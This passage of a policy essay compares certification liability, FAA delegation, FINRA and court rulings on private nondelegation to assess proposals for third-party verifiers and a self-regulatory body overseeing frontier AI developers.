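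In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance, but told a lower court to reconsider the period that damages covered. The appeal court had awarded damages for implants from April 2001 onwards, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. In a separate case in 2021, a Paris court rejected the claims of women who received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Courts may therefore disagree by years about when a certifier's fault began to cause harm, even when the fault itself is clear.

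RINA argued that it had certified the Erika for Malta and therefore shared the immunity that protects states from foreign courts, a defence that was not open to TÜV. In 2012 the Cour de cassation accepted that a society doing such work could in principle have this immunity, but found that RINA had waived it. American law also gives the FAA strong protection. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that victims of air accidents could not sue the federal government over the FAA's decision to spot-check aircraft instead of examining everything.

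The FRONTIER Act would make AI verifiers liable only for wilful misconduct, which would give them more protection than TÜV Rheinland had. The French courts found TÜV careless, not dishonest. Under the Act, a verifier that carelessly overlooked an obvious gap in a developer's compute records would probably owe the victims nothing.

The bill's sponsors have a reason to limit liability. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer whose models have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. If the verifier had to pay for all the damage whenever a catastrophe happened, its expected cost would be $1 million a year, a fifth of its fee, and a single catastrophe would bankrupt it. But a law could cap damages for carelessness without abolishing them. The EU's shipping rules similarly let governments limit what a negligent classification society must repay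 them.

### What AI proposals take from aviation

The most prominent comparison between AI and aviation is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wants AI regulation to follow the model of agencies like the FAA. Models above a compute threshold would undergo tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could run the tests.

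Anthropic's accompanying framework sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, combined with tests of revenue or research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. To keep them from choosing a lenient one, Anthropic suggests a system that rates and assigns evaluators, similar to the random assignment that worked in Gujarat.

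These proposals copy aviation regulation's testing before release and its power to keep a product off the market. They leave out the use of the manufacturer's own employees as inspectors, the part that did most to shape the 737 MAX. Leaving it out is sensible, but it makes the FAA a less reassuring precedent. Amodei cites the FAA as a government agency that evaluates products itself, but at Boeing more than 1,000 company employees do much of this work. His proposal relies on private evaluators, so it is closer to Europe's system of notified bodies and would have the same weaknesses unless the assignment system worked.

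The proposals also omit production inspections like the FAA's, which check how Boeing builds its aircraft, including critical assembly work and compliance with the approved design. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is an inspection of the training run. Amodei's proposal uses compute to decide which models need testing, but his essay does not say who would verify the compute figures. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have the same gap.

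Aviation inspectors also work from detailed standards. They can test whether a wing bears a specified load, while AI evaluators have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape human control. Compute is easier to standardise because a law can define how to count operations. Officials could start by certifying compute totals while researchers develop better tests of a model's behaviour.

The FAA could take certification work back from Boeing in 2019 because it had inspectors able to do the job. Malta relied on RINA both for its surveys and for its audits of the ship's manager, and did nothing when RINA warned it about the manager. An AI agency that licensed private verifiers but employed no engineers could revoke a licence, but would then have nobody to inspect the developer until another verifier took over.

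## Industry bodies with power to punish their members

In medieval London, goldsmiths inspected one another. A statute of 1300 required the wardens of their guild to go from shop to shop testing the gold, and anything below the standard was forfeit to the king. Other guilds also gained the right to search workshops and seize bad goods. The wardens knew their craft well, but they were inspecting their own competitors.

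Historians disagree about how guilds used such powers. Sheilagh Ogilvie argues in *The European Guilds* (2019) that they often used quality rules to keep out competitors, while S. R. Epstein gave them more credit for passing on skills. In 1610 the English judge Sir Edward Coke ruled for Thomas Bonham, whom London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed for practising medicine without its licence. Coke objected that the college kept half of each fine, so it had a financial interest in the cases it judged.

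Congress has let private bodies in finance and horse racing fine people and stop them from working. These self-regulatory organizations write and enforce rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. By contrast, the American nuclear industry's institute cannot impose legal sanctions, and a private verifier under the FRONTIER Act could lose its own licence but could not punish a developer.

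### How FINRA punishes a broker

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Every brokerage firm must join, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Its $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA.

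The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, as Thomas notes in a second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. FINRA drafts the rules for brokers, but the SEC can reject or rewrite them. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones need SEC approval first, which often takes a few months.

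There are normally five steps between a finding and a final penalty. Congress has let FINRA take all five, but the SEC can act alongside FINRA or overrule it.

| Step | What FINRA does | What the SEC can do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Examines members and investigates suspected breaches | Examine members itself, and examine FINRA |
| Charge | Files a complaint or negotiates a settlement | Bring its own case |
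| Hearing | Appoints a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry | Hold hearings in its own cases |
| Penalty | Orders a fine, repayment, suspension or expulsion | Impose penalties in its own cases |
| Appeal | Hears a first appeal through an internal council | Uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty, after which the member can go to a federal court |

FINRA conducts thousands of examinations a year, according to a compliance consultant quoted in The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. Members must hand over records and answer questions, and FINRA can bar anyone who refuses. Thomas points out that people under investigation lack protections like the Fifth Amendment right to refuse to give evidence against oneself. Most cases settle without a hearing.

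An AI industry body with these powers could obtain a developer's scheduler logs much more easily than an auditor in Illinois could. If the logs showed 40 per cent utilisation but the developer had reported 35 per cent, the body's staff could bring a charge without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

But FINRA's powers depend on membership. It cannot demand records from a non-member company, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not sue to collect its fines. It can only suspend or expel a member that does not pay, so a broker who leaves the industry can ignore a fine. A similar AI body could not demand bills from a cloud provider unless the law made the provider a member or required it to cooperate.

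### How strict FINRA has been

Industry discipline in this market failed worst under FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied dealers' quotes for 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used odd eighths, such as one-eighth or three-eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense.

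Quotations alone could not prove that the dealers had colluded. But the SEC investigated, and in 1996 it censured the association for failing to enforce its own rules. The association had every dealer's quotations but lacked the will to investigate the pattern in them. Thomas says the scandal led the SEC to require more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public.

A later study suggests that discipline among brokers is still fairly mild. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used public registration records to follow all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. It found that 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly 72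 of every 100 offenders were still working in the industry a year later.

Many of these cases were customer complaints that ended in a settlement, so the figures reflect employers' decisions as much as FINRA's. The study also did not compare FINRA with a public agency doing the same work. Firms' own complaints suggest that FINRA is stricter than the SEC. One executive told The Daily Upside that brokers would prefer to report directly to the SEC because it has fewer rules. A House bill would transfer FINRA's rulemaking, examination and enforcement powers to the SEC, although hundreds of employees left the SEC in 2025.

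FINRA also spends the money it collects in fines, which Thomas lists among the unresolved criticisms of it. Coke made much the same objection to the College of Physicians. Congress could avoid the problem in an AI body by sending all its fines to the Treasury.

### Coal producers and the private nondelegation doctrine

American courts limit the power Congress may give an industry body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation may help the government regulate but may not exercise government power without adequate supervision.

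The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the coal, together with unions representing most of the miners, set wages and hours for all other producers. The Supreme Court struck this down. It especially objected to Congress giving this power to private companies whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they regulated.

The Supreme Court has never overruled that part of the decision, but it soon showed how Congress could comply with it. In 1940 it upheld a new coal law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission approved, rejected or changed them. The Court allowed the producers to take part because they were subordinate to the commission. Later disputes have mostly been about how much control an agency needs before a private body counts as subordinate.

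### Alpine Securities and expulsion

That question reached court when FINRA tried to expel the broker Alpine Securities through an expedited procedure. Alpine asked the court to stop the proceeding, arguing that FINRA was either a private body with too much unsupervised power or part of the government, in which case the Constitution required a different way of appointing its officials.

On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that expulsion differs from other penalties because the firm has to close its trading business at once, and winning at the SEC later cannot undo this. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the court based its order on Alpine's likelihood of success, so the ruling was not a final judgment.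 The majority let the rest of FINRA's case continue and, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024), did not decide Alpine's main constitutional challenges.

FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. FINRA has therefore kept nearly all its powers, but it cannot close a firm before the government reviews the case.

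### Three rulings on horse racing

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has had much more trouble in court. Congress created this private non-profit in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In November 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional because the FTC could not review the authority's policy choices. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the FTC change the authority's rules. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit struck the law down again, this time because of the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld it.

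In June 2025 the Supreme Court cancelled all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider them in light of its recent ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case the Court approved a telecommunications fund run with the help of a private administrator, because the government commission in charge made the final decisions.

The appeals courts have again disagreed about the horseracing law. The Sixth Circuit upheld it on 17 December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded that *Consumers' Research* did not change its earlier decision, and again rejected the authority's enforcement powers. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* lists these powers as subpoenas,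 searches and seizures, suspensions and fines.

The Sixth and Fifth Circuits disagree about when the government must step in. The Sixth Circuit found it enough that the FTC can overturn a penalty after the authority has imposed it. The Fifth Circuit held that "back-end review by the FTC does not subordinate the Authority", as quoted in *5th Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down HISA for Third Time* (2026) by the National HBPA, which was on the winning side. The Fifth Circuit's concern has some merit for AI inspections, because an agency that later cancelled a search could not make the searchers forget a developer's training methods.

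The Eighth Circuit had not issued a new ruling by June. The law remains in force, except where an injunction blocks it in the Fifth Circuit. Mondaq thinks the Supreme Court will likely take the case because the appeals courts disagree. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* describes a brief in which the libertarian think tank asked the Supreme Court also to consider whether the authority's directors hold so much federal power that the president, a department head or a court must appoint them. The Fifth Circuit had rejected that argument because it considers the authority a private body.

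### Proposals for an AI body

Thomas, a lawyer, proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI in April 2026, and leading companies soon took up the idea. In June, Google called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

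Other AI executives want different institutions. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts Amodei's plan for an agency like the FAA with Altman's plan for a US-led international forum.

Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests, up to 30 days before a model's release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. It would decide which developers to cover by setting thresholds on its own benchmarks, so they would not need to report compute for this purpose. But companies with influence over the body might choose benchmarks that suited them, so Thomas would leave the membership threshold to the supervising agency.

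Google and Thomas would both start with a threshold of 10^26 operations and later replace it with a test of capabilities. Google wants auditors to work from standard, predefined sets of documents, such as the summaries developers publish with each model, and to report confidentially to the new body after the company has had a chance to respond. An auditor with only these documents could not detect a false utilisation figure. Thomas would instead have the body's own staff audit a developer's practices from data selection through training to monitoring after release, and these audits could include the training logs.

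Critics object to giving the industry such a large role. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government must set binding safety standards and that audits must be mandatory and independent. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

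Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages, but in practice it neither lets civil servants earn $1 million nor exempts agencies from slow rulemaking. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, is a partial counterexample. It is an industry-funded non-profit that pays above government scales, but the SEC appoints its members and the audit firms have no seats. Congress can therefore create a body that pays for expertise without giving the regulated companies votes.

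None of these proposals had become law by late November, when Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* described the federal approach as largely voluntary. A government task force that President Trump created on 4 October has until about 1 February 2027 (120 days) to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

### Which powers an AI body could hold

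An AI body could safely draft rules, as long as a public agency approved them and had the power to change them. Courts disagree about whether such a body could also investigate and punish. The table's middle column follows the Sixth Circuit's reasoning and, for closing a company, the Alpine decision. The right-hand column follows the Fifth Circuit's horseracing decision. No court has applied either column's reasoning to AI.

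| Power | If later review is enough | If the agency must be in control from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Write rules | Agency approves and can change them | The same |
| Demand logs and question staff | Body acts, agency can intervene | Agency authorises or directs it |
| Fine a developer or suspend a model | Body decides, agency can reverse it | Agency decides or confirms it first |
| Close a developer | Agency reviews it first | The same |

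By the reasoning in Alpine, the body might also need approval before ordering a developer to destroy a model's parameters, because overturning the order later would not restore them. A suspension of even a few months could be just as final for a young company with little money.

Thomas would have the body carry out examinations and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring. The supervising agency would handle major violations that called for large fines or the suspension of a released model. It could also enforce the rules itself if the body did nothing, and punish the body for neglecting its duties. This arrangement might satisfy even the Fifth Circuit if the agency used its powers regularly, but would be less likely to if the agency kept them in reserve.

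An agency must understand the evidence to review a case properly. The SEC has more experience supervising industry bodies than any other agency, but Thomas says it lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate AI models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. To review a disputed compute figure, the agency would need at least one engineer who could read the logs.

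Thomas also wants the body to be independent of the president, who can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Under Thomas's plan, only the board could remove its own members. But if the Supreme Court accepted Cato's argument about appointments, the government would have to appoint the directors of any body with comparable powers, which might give the president the influence over them that Thomas wants to prevent.

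### When there are fewer than ten members

Thomas estimates that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, and a threshold of 10^26 operations might bring in fewer than ten. He sees this as an advantage because the public and the supervising agency could watch a few developers closely, whereas Bernard Madoff hid a huge fraud among thousands of brokers. He also expects companies to support enforcement against their rivals, since each rule burdens some of them more than others.

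That second argument is weaker if each company expects to be accused in turn. Salaried examiners would help, because a developer could not retaliate by inspecting the examiner's employer. Hearings would be harder to protect from retaliation. Suppose the body had six members and copied FINRA's panels, in which two of the three seats go to people from the industry. Only five companies could supply panellists for any case, so each would judge a given rival in 40 per cent of that rival's cases, knowing that the rival might soon judge it. Retired engineers and academics would be safer panellists.

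The board raises a similar problem. Thomas first proposed a seat for every company, but later preferred elected industry governors, with independent governors holding two or three more seats than they do. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. If there were four industry governors, any two could block a candidate they considered too strict. The supervising agency could veto candidates but not install one. Congress could weaken the industry governors' blocking power by letting the agency fill any seat that stayed empty for more than, say, three months.

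In a body with six members, any four would make up two-thirds of the industry by number, the same share that coal producers needed by output in 1935. Four companies with similar technology could favour a way of counting compute that put the other two over a threshold. A court might accept such a rule if a public agency had examined it independently, but it would have more reason to be suspicious than when 3,000 brokers adopt a record-keeping rule.

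A small membership also makes the strongest penalty less credible. When FINRA expels a broker, customers can choose from thousands of others. Closing one of six AI developers could disrupt hospitals, banks and government departments that rely on its models, so officials might refuse to confirm the decision. The body would need penalties it could use, such as banning a developer from starting new training runs above the threshold while letting its existing services continue.

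Members might also gain influence through their fees. If six companies shared the costs equally, each would provide about 17 per cent of the budget, whereas the average FINRA member provides about 0.03 per cent. Thomas would instead charge compute suppliers a percentage of spending on compute, within limits set by Congress, and the suppliers would pass the cost on to their customers. This would make the body less dependent on any one developer and create a record of compute sales that examiners could compare with developers' reports. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be among the largest payers, and each develops AI models or owns part of a company that does.
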